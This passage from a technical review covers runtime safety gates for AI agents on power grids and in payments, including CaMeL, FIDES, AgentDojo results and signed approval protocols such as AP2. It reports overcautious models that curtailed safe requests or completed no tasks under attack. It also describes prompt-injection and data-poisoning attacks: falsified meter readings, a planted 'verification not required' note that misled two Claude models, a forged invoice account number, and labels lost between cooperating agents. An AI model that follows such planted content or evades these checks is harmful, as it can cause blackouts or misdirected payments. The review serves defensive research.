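The test used a simulated local network with 26 solar installations. Each request was for some of them to export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A request was unsafe if it would push the voltage at any point in the network above 1.05 times its nominal value. The gate used a full alternating-current model and a standard statistical test for bad data. It approved 3% of the unsafe requests when the data was genuine, and 95% when an attacker falsified the readings from the solar installations.

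Xia's own gate also reads the electricity meters of four customers near the installations, over a channel the attacker does not control. It adds the predicted rise to the metered voltage and refuses if the sum is too high. For example, if a meter reads 1.046 and the model predicts a rise of 0.006, the sum is 1.052 and the gate refuses, even if the falsified data put the present voltage at 1.040. Where it can, the gate first makes a quarter or half of the change and checks that the voltage responds as predicted. The gate approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests.

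However, it also refused 22% of the safe requests. This is less bad than it sounds, because Xia deliberately chose requests close to the limit. Margins did far worse on the same requests. A margin of 0.5% refused 51% of safe requests and still approved 71% of unsafe ones under attack, while a margin of 1% refused every safe request and still approved 22% of the unsafe ones.

How the gate uses the extra readings also matters. When Xia fed the same four meters into the overall estimate of the grid's state, the many false readings largely outweighed them. With both methods tuned to the same rate of false refusals, this combined estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the direct comparison approved 8%. Under attacks designed specifically against each gate, the rates were 78% and 20%. Independent meters also did not fully solve the problem of wrong records. When the utility's files listed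 an installation on the wrong one of the three phases, the error affected both the model and the interpretation of the meter, and the gate approved 12% of unsafe requests.

Unlike Rafy, Xia tested real language models, using three versions of Anthropic's Claude. The models could read the meters themselves and usually did so without a gate. Across 174 unsafe requests with falsified data, none of their decisions broke the voltage limit. Xia then added a note to the data saying that verification was not required. Haiku, the smallest model, approved two unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus was not misled.

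The models were also overcautious. In safe cases, they allowed only 68% to 76% of the requested export. A simple script that trusted the data, backed by Xia's gate, allowed 96% but let a few more violations through.

In a second test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool, and did so in at least 93% of cases. Making the call compulsory did not reduce their violations, because nearly all those that remained were commands the gate had wrongly approved. A script that never called the gate broke the limit in all 52 unsafe cases with falsified data when the check was optional, and in none of them when it was compulsory, because the script then could not act at all. Enforcement therefore protects against an agent that skips the check, but not against errors in the check. The evidence covers one family of models and one simulated network.

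### Repeated proposals

An agent that meets a refusal can propose something else. Wan and colleagues calculate what this does to a gate that judges each proposal with a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a bad one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad proposals gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%,

and with fifty proposals it is 92%. The agent needs no bad intentions for this, since trying again after a refusal is how such systems normally work.

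A simulation's errors are not independent, because one wrong load measurement affects every prediction. If the bad proposals all depend on the same wrong measurement in the same way, ten tries are no more likely than one to get a bad command past the simulation. If each proposal depends on a different part of the model, the agent is in effect searching for the part that is wrong.

Wan and colleagues solve this by working out the permitted commands before looking at any proposal. On the three-bus grid, the gate could first establish with 95% probability that the load is between 60 and 90 MW. It would then permit only commands that are safe for every load in that range, which excludes opening line 1–2. The gate could release an unsafe command only if the load were outside the range, so the chance of this at that moment is at most 5%, however many commands the agent tries. The risks of separate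 decisions still add up over a day, so a gate that makes hundreds of them needs a much smaller chance of error for each.

### Safe steps that lead to an unsafe place

TwinGridShield checks one command at a time. Suppose the gate lets the agent disconnect up to 10% of a district's load per command, measured against the load at that moment. After ten commands at the limit, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the original load is left. As with the ten refunds of $499, the state s has to include what the agent has already done.

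Commands can also interfere with each other. On the three-bus grid with a load of 75 MW, opening either line 1–2 or line 1–3 alone is safe, but opening both cuts off bus 3. If the gate simulates the second command on the grid as the first left it, it will reject the second. But if two agents submit the commands at the same moment and the gate tests both on the same snapshot, it will release both. The gate must therefore handle commands one at a time and update the snapshot in between.

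Some commands are harder to screen because they are safe now but leave the grid unable to cope with a later failure. With all three lines closed, the grid survives the loss of line 1–3 because 75 MW can flow through bus 2. If line 1–2 is already open, losing line 1–3 blacks out bus 3. Operators normally require the grid to survive the loss of any single line, and they simulate each loss in turn. Rafy's gate does not yet run these simulations, but the preprint lists them as future work.

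The general solution is to check whether a safe response will still exist after the command. Let V₀ = S, and let Vₖ₊₁ be the states in S from which some available action leads into Vₖ, whatever the load does in the meantime. Operators can keep a grid in Vₖ safe for at least k more steps, so the gate should require P(s, x) ∈ Vₖ.

Suppose a command would open line 1–2 in the morning, and the load may rise from 75 to 90 MW by the evening. Opening the line is acceptable if an operator can close it again in time. But if a crew is going to take the line down and the operator may disconnect at most 5 MW of load, a load of 90 MW would leave at least 85 MW on an 80 MW line. The gate should therefore refuse the command in the morning, even though the predicted state is within every limit.

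Simulating sequences of actions takes far more computing than a single prediction, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that simulating more candidate actions makes learned grid controllers safer but slower.

### Fallbacks, shields and barrier functions

Run-time assurance, the practice of checking an untrusted controller while it runs, is much older than language models. In its classic form, the Simplex architecture, a fast but unverified controller runs the system until a monitor finds that its next action would be unsafe. A simpler, verified controller then takes over. As Wan and colleagues stress, the monitor has to switch while the simpler controller can still keep the system safe, so it must check that each action would leave that possible.

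| Method | What happens to an unsafe proposal |
|---|---|
| TwinGridShield | The gate refuses it, leaves the grid alone and alerts a person |
| Simplex | A verified controller takes over |
| Shielding | The shield blocks it or substitutes a safe action |
| Barrier function | The filter changes it as little as possible |

Checking a command before releasing it is usually called shielding when the controller has learned by trial and error. A shield can operate both during and after training. A controller with a good record behind a shield may still be unsafe without one.

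Barrier functions suit quantities that change continuously, such as the grid's frequency. Let h measure the distance to the limit, so that h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −c·h,

where c is a positive constant. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−ct), so h never becomes negative. A system that starts in the safe region stays there.

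*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) gives 0.5 Hz above or below nominal as a typical frequency limit. Suppose the frequency is 0.3 Hz too low, leaving a margin of h = 0.2 Hz, and let c = 0.5 per second. The frequency may then fall by at most ch = 0.1 Hz per second, and this maximum shrinks as the frequency approaches the limit. If the controller's command would let the frequency fall by 0.25 Hz per second, the filter adds just enough power to slow the fall to 0.1 Hz per second.

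The guarantee holds only if every state allows at least one command that satisfies the inequality. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, apply such filters to the inverters that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. An inverter already at full power can't add more, even if the inequality requires it, so they calculate how far the frequency may stray past its limit when spare power is short or the frequency estimate is wrong. Albustami and colleagues warn that when a program has learned a barrier function from data, researchers have usually tested it on examples instead of proving that it works.

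### Google's cooling controls

In 2018, Google's AI system for cooling its data centres became one of the first learned controllers to run large industrial equipment behind such checks. The system had been recommending settings for the fans and pumps since 2016. Managers decided whether to follow its advice, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The operators found this laborious, so Google let the system act by itself.

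*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted energy use under different settings, and discarded any setting whose predicted result was too uncertain. It checked the best remaining setting against limits written by the operators and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own limits before applying it. If the AI broke a limit, control passed smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could return to the ordinary automatic rules at any time.

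Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings, which still averaged about 30%. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the local check rejected a command, so it is hard to tell how much of the safety came from the check and how much from the narrow range.

Researchers have since applied learned control to power grids, notably in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held from 2019 to 2023. Google's system controlled real machines, whereas the 2026 grid studies described here were all simulations. Grids are also harder to control safely, because a data centre could fall back on conventional rules that were known to work, while a grid in trouble may quickly need an unusual action.

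### When doing nothing is unsafe

Unlike a process plant, a grid has to keep supplying its customers while loads rise and lines fail. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, measured the effect of inaction on the same 14-bus network that Rafy used. A controller that never acted kept the grid running for an average of 10.5% of the test period, while their best learned controller kept it running for 98.4%. The best controller simulates sequences of switching actions before choosing one, and it intervenes only when a line is close to its limit. One of the simpler learned controllers lasted for just 1.1% of the period, less than the controller that never acted.

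Zetto and colleagues' simulation is part of the controller, so it isn't an independent check. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), Gitesh Malik put a separate shield around a learned controller. The shield simulates each action one step ahead and, if the action would overload a line, takes no action instead. The results below are from tests that began with the loss of a line.

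| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak line loading | Refusals per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 24 |
| Two-level learned, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the simple controller's survival time, but lines were still overloaded because refusing an action cannot remove an existing overload. The better controller survived because it proposed useful actions, and the shield rarely had to intervene. These figures may be unreliable because the preprint is unfinished and still contains a reminder to insert its charts.

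TwinGridShield has the same weakness. Suppose line 1–2 is out of service and line 1–3 is carrying 90 MW, 10 MW more than its rating. The agent proposes to disconnect 5 MW of load. The predicted flow is 85 MW, which is still too high, so the gate refuses and the line stays at 90 MW. Applied literally, the rule would also refuse a proposal to do nothing, even though refusing it would have the same effect as approving it. A person may step in after the alert, but Rafy did not test how quickly they would need to act.

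The rule therefore needs an exception, just as trading firms that have exceeded their limits must still be able to sell. If doing nothing would leave the grid outside S, the gate could release any command that reduces the total overload without breaking a new limit. In the example, 5 MW over the rating is better than 10. But the limits on load shedding must stay in force. Otherwise, an agent that had been misled about an overload, or had caused one, could use the exception to black out a whole district.

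## Tracking which data may influence a payment

A grid operator can simulate a command before releasing it, but no simulation can show whether a bank account belongs to the right company. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent pay invoices of up to $5,000. A user asks it to pay the invoice in `march.txt` from Harlow Print, a regular supplier. Someone has replaced Harlow's account number in the file with their own. The agent reads the file and asks to send $1,840 to that account.

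The permission rules allow the call because paying invoices is the agent's job, and the amount limit allows it because $1,840 is less than $5,000. The model's resistance to prompt injection doesn't help, because the model has learned to ignore instructions in documents, and this file contains a wrong account number but no instructions. To stop this payment, the gate needs a record of where the account number came from.

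### Biba's integrity rule

In 1977 Kenneth Biba published a model for computers that hold both reliable and unreliable data. The model gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. A program may not write to data above its own level. It also may not read data below its own level, because it could then copy unreliable data into a reliable record.

An invoice from outside the firm has low integrity, and an instruction to the bank has high integrity. Biba's rules, read strictly, forbid the paying agent to open the invoice. A milder version lets a program read low-integrity data but then lowers the program's own integrity level to match. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this version to AI agents, so a model that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise a high-integrity action. An agent that opens `march.txt`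 therefore can't pay anyone afterwards.

This rule stops the fraud, but it also stops most of the useful work. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured the loss on simulated banking tasks. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o solved 98.8% of the tasks without such a rule and 37.5% with it.

A less drastic method labels each value instead of the whole agent. This is called information-flow control. Let ℓ(x) be the label of x, either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). Anything computed from x and y gets the label

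ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

which is T if both labels are T, and U otherwise. The gate can then release a payment only if

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(recipient) ⊔ ℓ(amount) = T,

where ℓ(call) is the label of the decision to pay.

In an ordinary program, the computer can follow every value and label the results. Nobody can do this reliably inside a language model, where anything the model has read may affect anything it writes. If the model that decides whether to pay has read the invoice, its whole output has to count as untrusted.

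### How CaMeL handles the invoice

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, gets round this by using two models. Its designers presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on an idea that the programmer Simon Willison had published in 2023. It has three parts, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026):

- A planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted data. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
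- A reading model extracts facts from untrusted text. It has no access to tools.
- An interpreter runs the program. It tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and before each tool call it runs a policy that allows or denies the call on the basis of these tags.

For the request "Pay the invoice in march.txt", the planning model might write this:

```
text    = read_file("march.txt")
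account = ask_reader("Which account should we pay?", text)
amount  = ask_reader("How much is due?", text)
send_money(account, amount)
```

The interpreter then tags the values as it goes.

| Item | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to call `send_money` | The user's request | T |
| `text` | A file from outside the firm | U |
| `account` | The reading model, from `text` | U |
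| `amount` | The reading model, from `text` | U |

If the file also contained an instruction to make a second payment, the instruction would have no effect. The planning model never receives the file, the program contains only one `send_money` call, and the reading model can't call tools. The file can change only the values of `account` and `amount`.

The false account number is such a change, so separating the two models doesn't stop it, but the policy does. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for this case that forbids `send_money` if either the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data. The interpreter finds that both are marked U and blocks the call.

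It would refuse a genuine invoice as well, because the label records where a number came from and not whether it is right. To get Harlow paid, the program needs a better source. If the user asks the agent to pay Harlow Print for the March order, the planning model can write this instead:

```
account = supplier_account("Harlow Print")
amount  = order_total("Harlow Print", "March")
send_money(account, amount)
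```

The name comes from the user, and the account and amount come from the firm's own records, so every label is T. The invoice no longer influences who gets the money.

### When the document has to decide something

Often the user can't name the supplier. If the user asks the agent to pay every invoice in a folder, the agent has to get each supplier's name from the invoice. The name is then untrusted, and so is the account number the program looks up with it.

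Somebody has to decide that this much influence is acceptable and relabel the value as trusted. This step is called endorsement, and Clark and Wilson's rule C5 covers it for outside input. The risk is much smaller if the reading model can only choose from a fixed list. With 64 approved suppliers, the document controls at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits of the program's data. A forged invoice could still get the wrong supplier paid, but a thief would have to get onto the list first to receive the money.

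FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, includes each answer's type in its label. A policy can therefore accept a yes or no from an untrusted document and reject free text. The planning model in FIDES works step by step, without needing a complete program in advance. The system replaces untrusted results with variable names, which the model can pass on without reading the results.

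Some tasks can't be reduced to a choice from a list. For example, a user might ask the agent to read a letter and do whatever it requires. Costa and colleagues classify about 44% of the banking tasks, and 5% of the office tasks, as ones where the right steps depend on the data. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks most of these as intended. The user may have had good reasons for the request, but the labels contain no information about that.

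*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a more permissive agent called Randori. Its planning model first tests its program on an artificial copy of the bank until the program works. The model is also allowed to write endorsements into the program before it has seen any real untrusted data. This makes Randori more useful, but it could endorse the account number in `march.txt`, which would let the payment to the thief go through.

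### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the measurements use AgentDojo, a test of how well agents work when some of their data is hostile. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines 97 tasks in four simulated settings with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. The banking part pairs each of its 16 tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, with each of 9 attackers' goals, making 144 cases.

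The first two rows below come from Costa and colleagues. The others come from Garby and colleagues, who ran each case up to three times. FIDES and Randori ran with their policies enabled.

| System | Model | Banking tasks solved | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 48 of 144 |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0 of 144 |
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
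| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |

On these figures, Randori offers the best current balance between security and task completion for banking. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of the 1,296 runs that included one, and Randori solved between 65% and 75% of the tasks. But there were only 16 tasks, and the margins of error on the GPT-5.2 results are about 19 to 27 percentage points either way. Garby and colleagues didn't report results for an undefended agent, so Randori's effect on the share of tasks GPT-5.2 solves is unknown.

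On AgentDojo, CaMeL's policies nearly halve the number of tasks solved and stop only one more attack. This result understates the policies' value, because AgentDojo's attacks are written as instructions to the agent, and fixing the program in advance already defeats most of those. Only the policies help against an attack that supplies a wrong account number with no instruction attached.

The zero for FIDES needs a similar caveat, because the policy that Costa and colleagues tested for `send_money` checked ℓ(call) but ignored the labels of the recipient and the amount. FIDES could therefore have paid the thief's account in the Harlow example without breaking its policy. Their paper also describes the stricter rule, which checks all three labels and would have refused the payment.

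Others have run CaMeL on the whole of AgentDojo. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it solved only 29 of the 97 tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same result. In *Kairos* (October 2026), CaMeL solved 40.4% of tasks and 0.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with between 28% and 47% against the three undefended agents in that study. These papers all propose rivals to CaMeL, so their authors had little reason to tune it, but they agree that it stops nearly all attacks and leaves most tasks unsolved. SecureClaw itself, which keeps the usual step-by-step way of working, solved 59 of the 97 tasks, though CaMeL stopped the most attacks.

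CaMeL is also expensive to run because it uses more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent needed.

Newer models resist AgentDojo's attacks fairly well without these defences. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that 4.3% of attacks on the banking tasks succeeded against an undefended agent using DeepSeek's chat model. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested 20 attacks on each of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and none succeeded, though with so few cases the true rate for each model could still be as high as 15%. Fable 5 also completed none of its users' tasks while under attack, so an attacker could still stop the work.

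A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how well a defence will handle new ones. *The Same Zero* describes a defence that only added warnings to the model's instructions. No attacks succeeded in the paper's own test, but 1.9% succeeded on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

### What is guaranteed

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. First, the agent's tool calls follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one. Second, the interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call.

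The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. If a thief has already persuaded the accounts department to change Harlow's entry in the supplier register, the false number is labelled T and the payment goes through. Labelling was also easier in the tests than it would be in a bank. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a bank can't know in advance which fields thieves will use. Labels also don't prevent errors that involve no attacker, such as a planning model misinterpreting the request and paying for the wrong month's order.

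CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues point out that the interpreter changes a variable's label only in the branch that runs. Suppose a program changes a public variable only when the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable still counts as public, although its value reveals something about the balance. Schneider identified the same problem with monitoring information flow in a single run.

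Garby and colleagues have a machine-checked proof about the interpreter that Randori runs on. It shows that changing the untrusted data cannot change the trusted results of a program without endorsements, except by preventing the program from finishing. For programs with endorsements, the proof covers only the secrecy of data, so it does not protect an account number that the program has endorsed. Without endorsements, the share of banking tasks that Randori solved fell from 75% to 62.5% on one model and from 65% to 54% on another.

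The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. One agent may include a value from an untrusted document in its request to a second agent. The second agent treats the whole request as its user's words, so the value loses its label and reaches a planning model. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels. The difference between 0.2% and zero is small, but the attack they demonstrated shows that the guarantee can fail in this way.

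Another advantage of a complete program is that software can check it before it runs. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, applies model checking to the program. It would reject the first Harlow program before the agent opened the file, and prompt the planning model for a better one. It can also check that a program eventually closes every ticket it opens, which no monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce. Because it simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

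### What the user reads and approves

None of these systems prevents a document from misleading the user. If the user asks for a summary of an invoice that contains false information, the summary can repeat it. The gate doesn't block the summary, because showing text to the user isn't a payment. The user may then order the payment themselves, and the system treats everything in that order as trusted.

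*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a harmless case that AgentDojo counted as a successful attack. A user asked an agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted praise for a second hotel in the first one's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted praise, which the policy allowed. Costa and colleagues suggest that the system could mark such text as untrusted on screen, since it still has the text's label.

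A firm will probably want a way to make payments that the gate refuses, and the obvious way is to ask the user to approve them. If the firm pays 400 invoices a month and takes every account number from the invoice, the user gets 400 requests, nearly all of them for genuine payments. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", the same weakness as in Citigroup's soft blocks. If the user approves every request, the policy no longer stops any payments.

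The remedy is to reduce exceptions by taking account numbers from the supplier register, so that only new suppliers and changed accounts need a person's approval. That might be ten cases a month, few enough for someone to phone each supplier. In the test in *aiAuthZ*, a strict list of permitted payees reduced the share of tasks solved from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. A person should decide such a case with the account number and its origin on the screen, and the approval should cover only that payment.

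## Signed approvals for a single AI action

Suppose a manager approves the $1,840 payment to Harlow Print on Monday, and the agent sends it on Thursday. By then the agent may have picked up a different account number, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand, or the manager may have cancelled the order. Security engineers call this the gap between check and use. A standing permission, such as "the agent may pay invoices of up to $5,000", makes the gap very long, because the only check happened when somebody wrote the rule, perhaps a year ago.

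An execution grant narrows the gap. It is the approver's signed permission for one specified action, and it can be used only once and within a limited time. The gate compares the grant with the finished request just before releasing the request.

| The grant must fix | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| The exact action and all its parameters | The agent can change the account number after the approval |
| The actor | Another program can copy the grant and use it |
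| The destination | A grant for the test system also works on the live one |
| An expiry time | The payment can go out months later |
| Single use | The supplier can get the money twice |

The grant usually contains a hash of the approved request x. When the agent presents a request x′, the gate releases it only if H(x′) = H(x). Both sides first have to write the request in the same standard form, since "1840" and "1,840.00" have different hashes. They also have to include every field that matters. If the currency is missing from the hash, someone can turn $1,840 into £1,840 without invalidating the grant. (Select-before-operate on the grid also requires an exact match before a timer runs out, but there the sender approves its own command.)

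The longer an approval lasts, the more likely it is that something it depends on will change before it expires. If such changes happen once a day on average, at random times, the chance of at least one within t days is 1 − e^(−t), which is 95% for three days, 4% for an hour and 0.35% for five minutes. Even five minutes leaves some risk, so the gate should also re-check whatever facts it can look up.

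### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025 to let AI agents shop on a user's behalf. Its signed approvals are called mandates, and there were three at launch. According to *Agents of Commerce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, an intent mandate set rules for the purchase, such as a maximum price. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a cart mandate for the final basket and a separate payment mandate.

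Version 0.2, which the payments company Eco dates to April 2026, has two kinds. As AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines them, a checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and a payment mandate covers the payment for it. When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent sends the contents of both mandates to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model. It shows the purchase to the user, asks for a fingerprint or similar proof, and signs both mandates.
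3. The credential provider, which supplies the user's means of payment, verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The card network may verify the mandate too.
4. The merchant verifies that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it signed, and starts the payment.
5. The merchant's payment processor verifies that the token is for this checkout. The merchant and the processor then each sign a receipt.

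Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can move the user's approval to a different basket. The companies that handle the payment can use the hash without seeing the items. To keep the items private, the specification requires the merchant to use a signature scheme with fresh randomness. Without it, identical checkouts would have identical hashes, and someone with a list of common baskets could look up what the user bought.

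The specification treats an agent as a potential attacker. A merchant may use a language model to talk to customers but must verify mandates with deterministic code.

### A purchase while the user is away

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The checkout doesn't exist yet, so the user can't approve it. Instead, the agent states its interpretation of the request, and the user signs "open" mandates, which contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent later finds a checkout that fits, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own private key. The merchant and the credential provider receive both kinds, so they can check that the purchase is within the limits the user signed.

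Suppose the open checkout mandate allows one pair of a particular shoe from Demo Merchant, and the open payment mandate allows up to $99.99, payable only to Demo Merchant.

| Checkout that the agent signs | Merchant's check | Credential provider's check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at $94 | Passes | Passes | Purchase |
| One pair at $199 | Passes | Fails, over the limit | Refusal |
| Two pairs at $47 each | Fails, wrong quantity | Passes | Refusal |
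| One pair at $94, plus $9 shipping | Passes | Fails, total is $103 | Refusal |
| One pair at $94 from another shop | Fails, shop not on the list | Fails, wrong payee | Refusal |

Only the credential provider checks the price limit, and only the merchant checks the number of shoes. A dishonest merchant could skip checking whether it is on the list, so the payment mandate should also name the payee.

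The row with shipping shows a refusal the user might not have wanted, since "below $100" could have meant the price of the shoes alone. The agent could also make a purchase the user doesn't want, such as a pair that can't be returned, because version 0.2 has no limits for return policies. Its limits cover the merchant, the items, the amount, the payee, the payment method, the date, and the number and total of repeat purchases. Developers can define further limits, and a merchant that isn't sure what the user wants can require the user to confirm the purchase personally.

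The guarantee of single use is weaker. The specification forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection, but this rule relies on the agent, which the specification treats as a potential attacker. If the user had listed two shops, a misled agent could present the same open mandate to both within a second, and each shop would see one valid purchase. The credential provider receives both payment mandates, so it could refuse the second if it keeps a record of the open mandates it has accepted. For mandates that allow repeat purchases, the specification does say that checking the limits requires a record of earlier payments.

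The specification also recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. The open mandate in the documentation's sample lasts an hour, and the agent uses it after 19 seconds. A user waiting for a sale might need a mandate that lasts for weeks, and in that time she may buy the shoes elsewhere. Because an open mandate can last that long and the agent decides which purchase it covers, it is closer to a small standing permission than to an execution grant.

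### Card networks and standards

The card networks have their own schemes. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token to use instead of the card number, and the network can recognise and restrict that token. These schemes focus on the agent's identity, whereas AP2 focuses on the user's approval of a purchase, so a shop could reasonably use both kinds.

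PYMNTS reports that Mastercard was also among more than 60 companies that supported AP2 at its launch, along with American Express, PayPal and Coinbase. Their support is evidence of interest, but not of how many people buy things this way. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, where two working groups are continuing to standardise it.

AP2 would benefit from a formal analysis like the one that found the gaps in DNP3's authentication. It has several parties, two modes and two linked mandates, and its rule on reuse depends on the agent behaving well. The specification and sample code describe what each party should check, but they don't measure how well those checks work when a product page contains hidden instructions. The limits should contain the damage, since a hidden instruction can't raise $99.99 to $500, but it could still affect which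 permitted purchases the agent makes.

### One grant for one transfer

AP2 covers shopping, whereas the execution-boundary profile that Wu and colleagues published in September 2026 is meant for any high-risk action, including software releases and commands to physical devices. The profile is a company preprint, and no independent team has implemented it yet. It sets out what a gate must check before issuing a grant and again when somebody uses that grant.

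Their worked example is a transfer of USDC, a digital token worth a dollar. A treasury employee asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC to Alice. The agent turns this into a complete request for 7,500 USDC with a maximum fee of 25. Two sets of rules apply:

- The root policy allows at most 10,000 USDC and requires evidence that Alice is on the approved list and that the account has enough money.
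- The operational policy, which changes more often, lowers the maximum to 9,000 USDC and requires evidence that enough people have approved.

Operational rules can add conditions but can't remove any from the root policy. If A(K, P) is the set of actions that root policy K and operational policy P allow together, then

A(K, P) ⊆ A(K, ∅),

where ∅ stands for an empty operational policy. The root policy therefore always prevails, like a forbid policy in Cedar. Each piece of evidence counts only if it is valid. If it is unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence, the gate refuses.

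When all the conditions hold, the gate records the decision and issues a grant. The grant starts as *issued* and can become *consumed*, *expired* or *revoked*, after which nobody can use it. When the agent presents the grant, the gate checks everything again, including that neither policy's version has changed. If someone has changed Alice to Bob, the hash no longer matches.

The final check, the change to *consumed* and the transfer must take effect as a single step. Otherwise, another program could empty the account between the check and the transfer.

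Wu and colleagues tested a small program that follows the profile. It gave the expected result in all 34 fixed cases and in 15 further checks, such as attempts to use an expired grant. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, requests to use a grant and to revoke it ran at the same time, and no transfer followed a revocation. These are good tests of whether the program does what its designers intended, but the same team wrote the rules, the program and the expected answers, and no real money moved.

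The profile may be too strict for a busy account. In the example, the gate records facts that include the version of the account's ledger, and these must be identical when the agent uses the grant. If this rule is taken literally, any other payment from the account would change the ledger and invalidate the grant, even if plenty of money remained. A treasury that makes hundreds of payments an hour would have to keep reissuing grants. It would be more practical to record only whether the balance covers the transfer.

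### Approving early with ZeroGate

Checking everything at the last moment takes time, especially if the reviewer is on another server. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) proposes getting the approval early and leaving only a quick local check for the end. The paper is a company preprint from September 2026, and Wang's own team ran all the tests.

A reviewer signs a pass for one exact action. Before the request goes out, a trusted component called the adapter reconstructs the action from the data it is about to send, instead of copying it from the pass. The gate compares the reconstructed action with the one in the pass. It then marks the pass as used, deducts from any quota and stores a receipt, all in one database transaction.

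Wang measured this on 4,800 small files that a program wrote to Microsoft's cloud storage, half approved in advance and half at the last moment. All the writes succeeded. The times below are 95th percentiles for the last step and averages for the whole process.

| Requests in progress at once | Last step, late approval | Last step, early approval | Whole process, late approval | Whole process, early approval |
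|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Early approval made the last step much shorter but lengthened the whole process considerably, because each pass had to wait while the reviewer approved the rest of the batch. It is useful when the agent knows the exact action early and has to wait anyway, as with a scheduled payment. But it widens the gap between check and use, which execution grants are supposed to narrow.

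Wang therefore asks when an early approval is as good as a late one. Under six assumptions, Wang proves that any request the gate admits would also have passed a full review at that moment. Most of the failures below are Wang's examples.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The reviewer applies the policy correctly and nobody can forge a pass | A faulty review produces a valid pass for a bad action |
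| The pass covers every fact that the decision depends on | The gate overlooks a freeze on software releases |
| The adapter sends exactly what it showed the gate | It shows the gate one file and sends another |
| The gate's copy of those facts is current | Head office has withdrawn the permission, but the gate still has the old record |
| The remaining checks on identity, time and budget are correct | A slow clock makes an expired pass look valid |
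| Checking a pass and marking it as used form one durable step | Two regions with separate databases each accept a copy of the same pass |

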